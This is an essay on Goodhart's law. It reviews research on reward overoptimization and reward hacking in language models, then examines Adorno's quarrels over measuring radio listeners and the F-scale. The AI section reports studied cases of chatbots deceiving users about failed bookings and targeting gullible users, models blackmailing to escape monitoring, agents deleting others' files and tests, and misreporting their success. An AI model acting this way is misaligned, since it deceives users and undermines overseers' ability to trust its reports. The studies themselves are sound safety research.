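Here α governs how fast the gold score rises at first, and β governs how strongly it later falls. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to its starting level of zero when d is 4. The researchers would reach the peak by keeping the best of about 150 answers, and would lose the whole gain only if they chose from about 24 million. Reinforcement learning covers much more distance for the same gain, so the gold score rises and falls more gradually.

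Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they extended the test to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a lower β, so the gold score fell less. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer cannot use their curves to work out how many comparisons to collect.

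Simple inaccuracy, such as luck in an exam score, would not produce this fall if the errors followed a bell curve, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variety of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the data the proxy learned from, training against the proxy will keep lengthening answers after length has stopped helping.

The same rise and fall appears in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either equation.

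### How often the true reward reverses

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for reversals in decision problems small enough for them to compute the true reward. In many of these problems, an agent moves around a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares, each carrying a reward or a penalty. The researchers drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. The agent moved at random when there was no optimization pressure and followed the proxy more closely as the pressure increased.

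The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. This share depends on which problems and mixtures the researchers sampled, so it does not estimate how often such falls occur in real systems. Some of the proxies were very close to the true reward, and a fall of any size counted. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a faulty proxy always fails under enough optimisation pressure.

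Their explanation is geometric. For example, a walker in a field might earn 2 points for every metre east and 1 point for every metre north, although only the metres north have true value. The walker earns points fastest by heading mostly east and partly north, so the true value rises too. At 20 metres east and 10 metres north of the start, the walker meets a fence running from north-west to south-east. Following it south-east still earns points, because each metre east earns more than each metre south loses. The walker ends up in the corner of the field, 30 metres east of the start and no metres north, with the points up from 50 to 60 and the true value down from 10 to 0. If the fence had run due north, the walker would have turned north and the true value would have kept rising.

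In the experiments, each point in the field represents a way of behaving, and the fences are the limits on what the agent can do. Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to derive a rule for when to stop training. The rule requires an estimate of the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behavior falls below the sine of that angle multiplied by the steepest gain the proxy allows.

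In the field, the angle is about 63 degrees and the threshold is 2 points per metre. The walker earns 2.24 points per metre on the first stretch but would earn only 0.71 along the diagonal fence, so the walker stops at the fence and keeps the 10 metres already gained. The walker would also stop at a fence running due north, because following it would earn only 1 point per metre, and would miss the gains further north.

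In the experiments, the rule prevented a fall in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. It also requires developers to know how wrong their proxy might be, and they lose the guarantee if they underestimate the angle.

### Approval from simulated users

When a score comes from people, training can also exploit differences between them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small, safety-trained chatbot and trained it further on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the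 booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to discourage them from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to give in. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward this, so they reduced the share who did to 2 per cent and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot encouraged these users and behaved appropriately with the other 98 per cent. The researchers report that it targeted them even when it was not told they were gullible.

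This result fits poorly with the idea, drawn from Adorno, that measures do harm by treating unlike people as equivalent. Here the training process picked up a real difference between users, and acting on that difference caused the harm.

The usual safeguards did not work well. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

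Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward harmful answers, so their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led chatbots to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

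### Effects beyond the training task

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether reward hacking spreads beyond the tasks where training rewarded it, which would make it harder to contain. They trained a language model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and instructions that hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

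Jose and Stastny then placed these models in unrelated situations. In one, a model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by inventing a legal violation and blaming a colleague for it. In another, a company plans to install a system to monitor the model, and the model has information it could use to blackmail its way out of being monitored. They combined the results with ratings of other conversations into one misalignment score, where higher is worse. The scores rose as the models learned to cheat, ending between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

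In some runs, the spread was prevented by an added instruction that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models still cheated on the programming problems, but elsewhere they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The harm therefore depended on how the instructions framed the cheating as well as on the gap between the tests and good programming. The mathematical models of Goodhart's law leave out the effect of framing because they treat a proxy only as a quantity to maximize.

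Jose and Stastny also tried to change the models' attitude beforehand by training them on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. When questioned, these models described it favourably, even when challenged. But their answers poorly predicted their later behaviour. After the same programming training, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had not been trained on the documents.

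These results come from one language model, with four or five runs in each condition. A similar study by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the added instruction. The faulty tests and the hints also made cheating very likely, so the experiment cannot show how often cheating would occur in ordinary training.

A system may also learn to produce whatever its grading program rewards. This is hard to detect because such a system behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two using versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different points in training that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and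 company leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that tempted them to break an explicit promise in order to finish it.

The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also drew attention to honesty in general, which makes the gaps more informative than the separate percentages. Their results cover coding tasks and may not hold elsewhere.

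This looks a little like value capture, but the experiment measures behaviour, so it cannot show whether the model cares about the score for its own sake or satisfies graders to serve some other goal.

### How often released agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of 17 safety benchmarks. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat when they carry out ordinary tasks for users. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a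 shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest, although every model had much the same opportunities to cheat. So an imperfect check does not make frequent cheating inevitable, and developers evidently have a good deal of influence over how often it happens. The tracker cannot show which of their choices matter, because the models differ in size, training data and much else.

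If each run had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, even this low rate would give about a 55 per cent chance of at least one case in 100 runs. Gray Swan compares finished models, whereas Gao and colleagues increased the pressure on a single model. Gray Swan's figures therefore do not measure whether GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat more if OpenAI trained it much harder on a flawed reward.

Developers also want to lower the cheating rate, and one way to do so is to train agents that recognize tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with users because they identified the situation as a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which reduces this risk but probably does not remove it.

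Other studies suggest that how often models cheat depends heavily on the task, the instructions and the method of detection. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 computer-hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, or 26.1 per cent counting only passes achieved without cheating. Strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under them, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

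Kouremetis contrasts these figures with an earlier check by NIST, the American standards institute, which found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of its records from a well-known set of such exercises. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI tested cheated at least once.

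Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

### One score against another

The "true objective" in these experiments is a score or label that the researchers chose. For Gao and colleagues it was the output of a reward model, and for Karwowski and colleagues it was a table of numbers. Williams and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny, relied largely on other language models to identify harmful behaviour. When the proxy improves and the true objective gets worse, the experiment shows that raising one measure made another worse. It cannot show that something of value escapes measurement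 altogether, because the researchers could detect the loss only by measuring it.

Suppose the gold model scores confident answers too highly because it learned from the judgements of people who overrated them. The proxy will learn the same preference, and training will make the chatbot more confident. Both scores will rise, so the experiment will count as a success even though readers become worse informed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the preferences people express and what they really want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of grasping it.

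For the same reason, these experiments could not refute Adorno if he claimed that some goods cannot be measured. Even if every proxy had tracked its gold score perfectly, he could have objected, as he did about surveys, that agreement between methods does not show that they measure what they are meant to study.

The researchers do rely on judgements that come before any score. Somebody had to decide that deleting another team's file was cheating before anyone could count such cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that both people and language models can be unreliable at recognizing reward hacking, and therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable by narrowing what it covers, which was Adorno's objection to operational definitions. The count would miss an agent that spoiled the task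 in a way nobody had planted.

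## Adorno's dispute with Lazarsfeld over measuring radio listeners

Adorno's suspicion of narrow measures owed much to his first American job. In 1938 he joined a research project whose methods included having radio listeners press one button when they liked what they heard and another when they disliked it. He thought such methods missed what mattered about music. The project's director, Paul Lazarsfeld, thought Adorno made large claims without evidence. One of Lazarsfeld's colleagues then used counting to test a claim close to one of Adorno's.

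### The project and its machine

The historian Malherek traces the Princeton Radio Research Project to the autumn of 1936, when John Marshall of the Rockefeller Foundation approached Hadley Cantril, a social scientist at Princeton, about a study of radio. The foundation made a grant the following year. Lazarsfeld, an Austrian émigré, ran the project from an office in Newark, New Jersey, and later from Columbia University. His co-directors were Cantril and Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS.

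Lazarsfeld had begun in market research. According to Frederico's *Recepção* (2008), Lazarsfeld recalled that his first study in Vienna was about why people chose a particular soap, and that it convinced him the same methods could explain why people voted socialist.

Lazarsfeld admired Adorno's music criticism. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, an article on Adorno's radio work, Horkheimer arranged at the last minute for Adorno to spend half his time at the Institute for Social Research in New York and the other half running Lazarsfeld's music study. Adorno left Europe without knowing what Americans meant by a "project".

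Lazarsfeld and Stanton had invented a machine, the Program Analyzer, to record reactions that listeners would have forgotten by the end of a programme. Tore Hallonquist and Edward Suchman describe it in a chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944). About ten people listened to a recording in a studio. They pressed a green button when they liked what they heard and a red one when they disliked it, and pens marked each press on a moving strip of paper. The researchers repeated this with more groups and added up the presses for every six seconds of the programme.

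In a test of a comedy for teenagers, for example, likes fell from 25 to 20 within half a minute of one scene, while dislikes rose from 8 to 14. The researchers then put the strip of paper on the wall and asked the listeners to explain their reactions. Boys said a character's giggling early in the scene was childish.

Hallonquist and Suchman knew that a press could be hard to interpret, and they relied on the interviews to find out what each one had meant. Writers put villains into melodramas to create suspense, for example, so listeners may press the red button hardest when they least want to turn the radio off. A producer who used the machine to remove everything people disliked could end up with a programme that nobody wanted to finish, which would be a case of proxy failure.

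### Where a like comes from

Adorno's first objection was much the same as his later objection to opinion polls. As Frederico explains, he thought that society had shaped listeners' reactions long before they entered the studio, so research should not start from their likes.

The best evidence for this comes from another study by Lazarsfeld's office. In Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1941* (1941), Duncan MacDougald followed popular songs from the composer to the listener. Once a publisher decided to "plug" a song by pushing performers and stations to play it, the song would probably become a hit. Listeners then picked it as their favourite without realizing that a publisher had chosen it weeks earlier. If they had pressed a green button for it, the machine would partly have recorded the publisher's campaign. But MacDougald discovered this by ordinary research, so the objection is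 a reason to also study what shapes listeners' choices, not to stop collecting data.

Researchers could also use the Program Analyzer to identify some influences on listeners' reactions by comparing groups. In a wartime test, one passage described Yugoslav guerrillas as ordinary clerks, doctors and plumbers. Approval rose far more among listeners with close relatives in the armed forces than among the others, although the first group had only 16 people.

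Such comparisons cannot detect an influence that everyone in the studio shares. If all the listeners had grown up with the same few stations and the same plugged songs, the researchers would have no unaffected group to compare them with. Adorno believed this was roughly the situation in America, and that people there were hardly capable of spontaneous experience any more. One of his examples, which is very thin evidence for a claim about a whole country, was a young colleague who asked him whether he was an extrovert or an introvert, as if she had learned to think in the categories of a questionnaire.

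### What the listeners heard

Adorno also objected that a record of what listeners like leaves out the music. Lazarsfeld wanted research to serve good causes, and one of his questions was how to bring good music to as many people as possible. Adorno replied in "The Radio Symphony", which also appears in *Radio Research 1941*, that a Beethoven symphony might not survive being broadcast.

Adorno's main example was the first movement of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which grows out of the short motif at its opening. The motif is almost nothing by itself, but Beethoven makes it interesting by moving it between groups of instruments and taking it from very soft to very loud, so that each repetition does something new. The radio of the time narrowed the range between soft and loud and blurred the difference between first and second violins. Adorno argued that listeners would therefore hear Beethoven's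 development of the motif as mere repetition, and would come to wait for the tunes. He compared this to reducing a cathedral to the size of a table, which changes more than its size.

A listener who reported enjoying the Fifth might therefore be enjoying something closer to light entertainment. Adorno wrote that "there is no justification for unqualifiedly accepting the listener's word" and concluded that research should examine what radio does to a piece of music before turning to listeners' reactions.

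Adorno's argument identifies a real gap in the button method, because listeners may press the green button whether they have followed the whole movement or only recognized a tune. The argument is weaker as an account of what listeners heard, because he inferred this from the score and the properties of radio sound without asking any of them. Researchers could have tested it by playing the same performance to one group in a hall and another over a loudspeaker, then comparing what each noticed. Part of his case also depended on the equipment of the 1930s, and better loudspeakers would weaken it.

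Adorno saw some progress in the loss. In a concert hall, a large orchestra surrounds its listeners and can work on them like a drug, especially in Wagner, and radio ended this effect.

### Letters to the station

Adorno's third objection concerned what listeners said in their own words. He read letters from fans of an educational station in the Midwest that broadcast classical music. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* reports that he found the same "standardized enthusiasm" in all of them. The writers thanked the station for widening their horizons, praised the profound qualities of great music and complained about jazz, but did not mention anything in the music itself. Adorno concluded that they were repeating the language of the announcer, who had encouraged them to show how cultured they were. He compared them to a customer who asks a baker for bread in the exact words of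 an advertisement.

A station that counted such letters as proof of its educational success would partly be counting repetitions of its own phrases. Suchman, who interviewed people who had discovered classical music through radio, also remarked that their vocabulary was often an exact duplicate of the announcer's. He gave no figures, although a researcher could easily have counted the phrases that letters and broadcasts had in common.

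Even a high count would not show that the letter writers' feelings were second-hand, because people who have never had a music lesson may lack words of their own for what moved them. People who write to radio stations are also unlikely to be typical listeners.

### Lazarsfeld's answer

Lazarsfeld published his side of the argument in 1941, in the journal of Adorno's institute. *Remarks on Administrative and Critical Communications Research* defines administrative research as research done for a public or private agency. The agency has a purpose, such as selling goods or explaining a government policy, and wants to know who is listening, what they prefer and how a message affects them.

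He quotes an invented case to show that the purpose need not be commercial. A speaker on a popular evening programme warns about a few foreign saboteurs, and hostility breaks out against foreigners in general. Interviewers discover that listeners took the warning to apply to all foreigners. Audience figures show that a rival programme had gone off the air for the summer, so the speaker had reached more of the less educated listeners than usual. The broadcasters then test new programmes on a small sample before trying to repair the damage. They could not have learned about the rival programme's listeners from the text of the speech.

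Some sponsors complained that one good guess was worth more than all these details. Lazarsfeld replied that honest speculation usually leads to several conclusions that cannot all be true, and that only empirical study can decide between them. For example, studies had found that the same characteristics predicted the votes of people who make up their minds during an election campaign and people with lasting party loyalties, even though it seems obvious that the two groups respond to different influences.

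Lazarsfeld aimed this argument at businessmen, but it also applies to Adorno. The Midwestern letters could mean that the writers had listened superficially, or that they had listened well and lacked the vocabulary to say so. Adorno chose the first explanation without testing it against the second.

The rest of the essay is a surprisingly generous account of Adorno's side. Lazarsfeld uses Horkheimer's term "critical research" for work that asks what role radio, film and the press play in society as a whole, whatever their owners intend. He breaks it down into four steps:

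1. The researcher starts from a theory of where society is heading, in this case towards a "promotional culture" in which everything is advertised.
2. A study of some particular thing, such as a radio programme, works out how it expresses this trend and strengthens it.
3. The researcher asks what this does to people, judged by ideas of human dignity and freedom.
4. The researcher considers remedies, if there are any.

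The first step is also the weak point, though Lazarsfeld does not pursue this. He says that critical researchers keep trying to refine and confirm their theory but take it for granted before each study. In the second step, they then ask how a programme expresses the trend, without allowing for the possibility that it doesn't express it at all.

Lazarsfeld raised the objection that critical researchers spend too much effort "showing up" things and too little finding facts or suggesting improvements. He answered that English writers and royal commissions in the nineteenth century had to make people notice child labour and slums before anyone would improve these conditions. He thought cultural damage might now need to be exposed in the same way.

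Lazarsfeld's best argument for critical research is that researchers who study the effects of broadcasts, however refined their methods, can study only what stations choose to broadcast. Critical researchers would also ask which ideas never reach the public because they would interest too few people or would not repay the investment. Lazarsfeld's own machine could not answer that question, since listeners cannot press the green button for a programme that was never made. He stated this argument against his machine at least as clearly as Adorno did.

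### How the music study ended

Lazarsfeld was less patient with the work Adorno handed in. He had asked for a classification of listeners that his staff could use. Adorno described one type, mostly women, for whom music was an image of a male partner and released hidden sexual desires. He added that amateurs weep at music while musicians practically never do. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, Lazarsfeld found this too abstract to use and complained that it had no empirical validity. He was right, because Adorno asserted the claim about weeping when he could have tested it by asking musicians.

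The project eventually dropped the music study, and Adorno left for Los Angeles. Jeřábek says in *Tři příklady spolupráce kvalitativního a analytického výzkumu* that Rockefeller Foundation officials did not understand Adorno's sharp criticism of society, and that Lazarsfeld tried hard to keep him in the project.

Pooley (2021), in *Data dependencies and funding prospects*, draws a different lesson. He pairs Adorno with James Rorty, another critical researcher whose work for the project ended early, and asks whether researchers who depend on an industry for data and money avoid questions about its ownership and business models. The project did depend on the radio industry. Lazarsfeld and Stanton thank it for both data and money in their introduction to *Radio Research 1941*, and Stanton was director of research at CBS. But they were willing to publish at least some of Adorno's criticism, since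 they printed "The Radio Symphony" in the same volume. His work suited the sponsors poorly and was also short of evidence, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

### Suchman's test

In the winter of 1939–40, Suchman studied subscribers to the programme guide of the Masterwork Hour, a classical music programme on New York's municipal station WNYC. The guide had 9,000 subscribers, and he sent a questionnaire to about every tenth one. After four more letters and appeals on the air, 95 per cent of them had replied. The follow-ups made the sample more representative, because the people who answered the first letter knew more about music than the rest. He also interviewed 50 of the subscribers.

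Suchman asked the subscribers whether radio had started their interest in serious music, developed an interest they already had, or merely given them another way to enjoy it. He also asked for their five favourite compositions. To rank the answers, he had 25 musically educated people sort 38 composers into better and worse, and used only the composers on whom at least three-quarters of the judges agreed.

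| What radio did for their interest | Share of subscribers (%) | Named mostly lower-ranked composers (%) | Named Bach (%) | Named Rachmaninoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started it | 15.2 | 46.9 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Developed it | 37.6 | 32.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| Only added to it | 47.2 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 1.3 |

Suchman concluded that radio was creating new listeners but giving them a "pseudo-interest" in music, familiarity without understanding. Jeřábek takes this as proof that Adorno was basically right, and that broadcasts cannot by themselves replace long acquaintance with music at home, in concert halls and in music schools.

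The difference in taste is probably real. Suchman compared listeners of the same sex, age group and education level, which gave him eight comparisons. In all eight, listeners who owed their interest partly or wholly to radio named higher-ranked composers less often, though the gap ranged from under 2 percentage points to about 21.

It is less clear that radio caused the difference, because Suchman did not compare listeners from equally musical families. Among those who said what had first led them to music, 55 per cent of the listeners with an independent interest mentioned their family, compared with 28 per cent of those whose interest radio had started. Children in musical homes presumably learn early which composers people admire. Without radio, many of the new listeners might have had no favourite composers.

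"Pseudo-interest" is also too strong a word for these figures, since just over half of the listeners who had started with radio named mostly higher-ranked composers. Suchman based the term partly on interviews in which these listeners said they listened in order to dream, to feel excited or to pass the time. He took these categories from Adorno's classification of listeners. But he interviewed mainly the new listeners and admitted that he could not show that experienced ones listened any differently.

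In "The Radio Symphony", Adorno had argued more specifically that radio suits music with rich sounds and attractive tunes but little structure, and he pointed to radio listeners' preference for Tchaikovsky. Suchman's figures fit this fairly well. New listeners named Rimsky-Korsakov, Dvořák and Rachmaninoff much more often than listeners with an independent interest did. In an appendix to the study, Adorno explained that all three wrote separate, songlike tunes that people can enjoy without following a whole movement, though he said this did not make their music worthless. But he had advised Suchman on the study, so he may have known the results when he wrote about radio listeners' tastes. Suchman's index also left out Tchaikovsky, because the judges split 11 to 10 on whether he was a good composer.

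### Adorno's own proposal for a test

Suchman admitted that his ranking measured whether listeners knew which composers they were supposed to admire, not whether they understood music. This was a serious fault for Adorno's purposes, because he had accused radio listeners of wanting to recognize great works in order to feel cultured, and someone who named Bach for that reason would have scored well.

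In a footnote, Suchman mentions a better method that Adorno had proposed. Researchers would test how well listeners could solve problems about how the parts of a piece are connected. They might play the opening of the Fifth and then a later passage, and ask whether the same motif was present. The tests would have produced numbers that researchers could use to compare people who learned about music from radio with people who learned at concerts. Suchman said only that such tests would not work in his kind of study, which relied on postal questionnaires. Adorno's radio papers, collected in *Current of Music*, also include a piece whose title describes it as an experiment on listeners' preferences between two popular songs.

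All this makes Adorno's best-known comment on the episode harder to take literally. Near the end of his life, he recalled in *Scientific Experiences of a European Scholar in America* that when he was asked to "measure culture", he reflected that culture might be the very thing that excludes a mentality capable of measuring it.

Adorno probably meant that people who approach a symphony to get a reading from it have already stopped listening to it as music, since claiming that nobody can measure anything about how people respond to music would contradict his own proposal. That may well be true of someone in a studio with a thumb on each button. It is less convincing as a general rule, because music teachers mark their pupils' ear tests every year and do not seem to love music any less.

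## The critical theorists' own instruments, from the F-scale to group discussions

Suchman never used the test of musical understanding that Adorno proposed, but a few years later Adorno helped write what became one of the best-known questionnaires in social psychology. In November 1944 he told Horkheimer that he had produced some questions about prejudice by "a kind of translation" from the chapter on anti-Semitism in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and that the work had been a lot of fun. Gordon (2016) quotes the letter in *The Authoritarian Personality Revisited* to correct the picture of Adorno as an isolated exile who suffered in America. The questions went into the F-scale, a measure of how receptive a person would be to fascism, which Adorno and three psychologists published in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950).

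Adorno's co-authors were Else Frenkel-Brunswik, who had trained as a psychoanalyst in Vienna; Nevitt Sanford, a Berkeley professor; and Daniel Levinson, a research student. The American Jewish Committee paid for the work. Fahrenberg and Steiner, in *Adorno und die Autoritaere Persoenlichkeit*, consider Adorno's part in the study less central than people often assume. But Sanford recalled that Adorno was very helpful in thinking up items for the F-scale. All four signed the chapter on the scale, and Adorno wrote four of the chapters on the interviews by himself.

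The team wanted to identify people who were not declared fascists but would readily accept fascism if it became a respectable movement. It hypothesized that a person's political, economic and social convictions often form a coherent pattern that expresses deep trends in the personality.

### Four scales

The team gave questionnaires to 2,099 people, mainly around San Francisco, as Mansour (2016) reports in *Introduction to "Remarks on the Authoritarian Personality"*. Three scales asked fairly openly about anti-Semitism, ethnocentrism (hostility to outsiders in general, combined with uncritical loyalty to one's own group), and political and economic conservatism. The F-scale, which came last, was less direct.

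Quality Research International, an online guide to social research, describes how the team built the anti-Semitism scale. The first version had 52 statements, based on what anti-Semites and their opponents had said and written. Respondents answered half of them one week and half the next. The team scored each answer from 1 for strong disagreement with an anti-Semitic statement to 7 for strong agreement. It allowed no neutral answer, so slight disagreement scored 3 and slight agreement 5. Totals ranged from 52 to 364.

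After trying the statements on 144 women students, the researchers checked how well each one separated high scorers from low scorers. They subtracted the average answer of the lowest-scoring quarter from that of the highest-scoring quarter. A good statement might average 6 in the top quarter and 2 in the bottom, a difference of 4. If both quarters averaged 5, the statement did not separate them, and the researchers dropped or reworded it. The ten statements that remained had an average difference of 3.68. To see whether the ten measured one thing, the researchers compared people's scores on one half of them with their scores on the other. The resulting reliabilities were 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

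In his essay on teamwork, Adorno complained that this way of choosing questions removes the subtle ones. He and his colleagues relied on it in Berkeley, although their ideas about anti-Semitism also influenced which statements they kept.

People who were hostile to Jews tended to be hostile to other minorities too, so the team began to treat anti-Semitism as part of a more general outlook. The conservatism scale correlated too weakly with the other two scales to be useful, and the team soon set it aside. The researchers had expected economic views to belong to the pattern, so in this case they used the data to correct their expectation.

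### Asking about something else

None of the F-scale's items are about Jews, Black people or other ethnic and religious minorities, although one is the statement that homosexuals deserve severe punishment. A more typical item is "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." Strong agreement scores 7 points, and slight disagreement scores 3. The researchers wrote the items to cover nine traits, including submission to authority, hostility to people who break conventional rules, superstition, cynicism and an exaggerated concern with other people's sex lives. The first version had 38 items, 17 of which counted towards two traits each.

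Martin (2001), in *The Authoritarian Personality, 50 Years Later*, explains that the F-scale was meant to measure ethnocentrism indirectly, because racists and anti-Semites might not admit their feelings. In 1945, anyone who recognized a question as being about Jews could also tell which answer was respectable, whereas a question about bringing up children gave no such hint. In the language of Goodhart's law, the F-scale was a proxy whose designers hid the objective so that respondents could not tailor their answers to it. This protects a measure only while respondents don't know what it is for, and *The Authoritarian Personality* published the scale's items.

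The disguise also made the scale harder to interpret. A devout grandmother might agree that children should above all be obedient and still welcome new neighbours. Her answer counts towards a measure of prejudice only because, on average, people who give it are more prejudiced than people who don't. The first version had a reliability of 0.74, making it less consistent than the scale of openly anti-Semitic statements. The team blamed the items rather than the theory and rewrote the scale twice. The later versions had a reliability of about 0.9.

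A more serious problem came from how the team chose the items. It wanted items that correlated with anti-Semitism and ethnocentrism but came from outside the usual political topics. In the final versions, scores on the F-scale and the ethnocentrism scale correlated at roughly 0.7 in group after group, so the result was not a fluke of the first sample. But the team had selected the items partly because they correlated with prejudice, so the correlation between the scales cannot also show that a distinct type of personality lies behind both. Quality Research International lists among the standard objections that the team used one scale both to measure prejudice indirectly and to test what prejudice is related to, and that these two aims conflict.

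### Mack and Larry

The team interviewed about 80 people from the high and low ends of the scales to find out what lay behind their scores. The interviewers asked about work, money, religion, childhood, sex and politics, and raters sorted the answers into about 90 categories. In the book's final chapter, *Conclusions*, the team reports that high scorers tended to have parents who dominated and exploited them, and that they took the same attitude to their partners and to God. Low scorers described more affectionate and equal relationships. They also had less in common with one another than the high scorers did.

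The interviewers had read each person's questionnaire beforehand. Martin adds that in nearly all the analyses the raters either knew who had scored high or had rated the whole interview, so one general impression could affect their ratings in every category. In his example, an interviewee said that breaking a man-made law was all right if it harmed nobody. He sounds like someone with standards of his own, but the book cites the remark as evidence that high scorers like him depend on outside authority.

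The book presents two young men as model cases, Mack for the high scorers and Larry for the low. Mack disagreed with an item calling for fewer laws and more devoted leaders, which a submissive person ought to have liked. The researchers decided that the item came too close to home and that he had therefore answered against his strongest feeling. Mack also said that his father had spent all his time with the children after their mother died, which he called admirable. The researchers described the father as "distant", in quotation marks, although according to Martin the word was not Mack's. They took Mack's praise to describe the father he wished he had had.

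If a yes from Mack is taken as evidence that he is submissive, and a no as evidence that he is too submissive to say so, then nothing he says can count against the theory. Interviewers do need some skepticism, because people sometimes idealize their parents, but Martin found no comparable suspicion of Larry.

Martin thinks the deeper mistake was to treat a position on a scale as a kind of person. The researchers defined a "high" as anyone who scored in the top quarter, then wrote as if the highs were a natural group with its own psychology. This is identity thinking, which is odd in a book that Adorno helped write.

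Adorno saw the difficulty with sorting people into types. In his chapter on types, he wrote that critics of typologies should remember that many people are no longer individuals in the old sense, or never were, because "the world in which we live is typed". On this view, the researchers simplified people no more than society already had. Martin replies that even if society does produce types, they need not be the ones the researchers obtained by cutting a distribution at the top quarter. Gordon points to a related circularity in the study, which treats thinking in stereotypes as a symptom of authoritarianism but then sorts people into stereotyped and individual ones.

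Martin's examples are stronger evidence against the interviews than against the questionnaires, because anyone who adds up the answers to an F-scale gets the same total, whatever they think of the respondent. Critics of the scale itself had other objections.

### Agreeable people, schooling and the sample

Every statement in the F-scale was worded so that agreement raised the score. A respondent who had no view on any of them but tended to agree mildly with whatever she read would get 5 points each time, above the midpoint of 4, and come out as somewhat authoritarian. The ethnocentrism scale contained only hostile statements, so she would come out as somewhat ethnocentric too. If half the variance in each score came from this habit, and the other half from opinions unrelated to those measured by the other scale, the two scores would still have a correlation of 0.5.

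Researchers had by then found that the F-scale correlated with measures of ethnocentrism, rigidity, dogmatism and suggestibility, among others. Jackson and Messick (1956) argued in *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* that the wording of the items might explain these correlations better than their content. One reply was that people who accept any confident statement are showing the submissiveness the scale should detect. That may be true of some, but others agree because they are polite or in a hurry, and when agreeing with any item raises the score, the scores don't separate the two groups.

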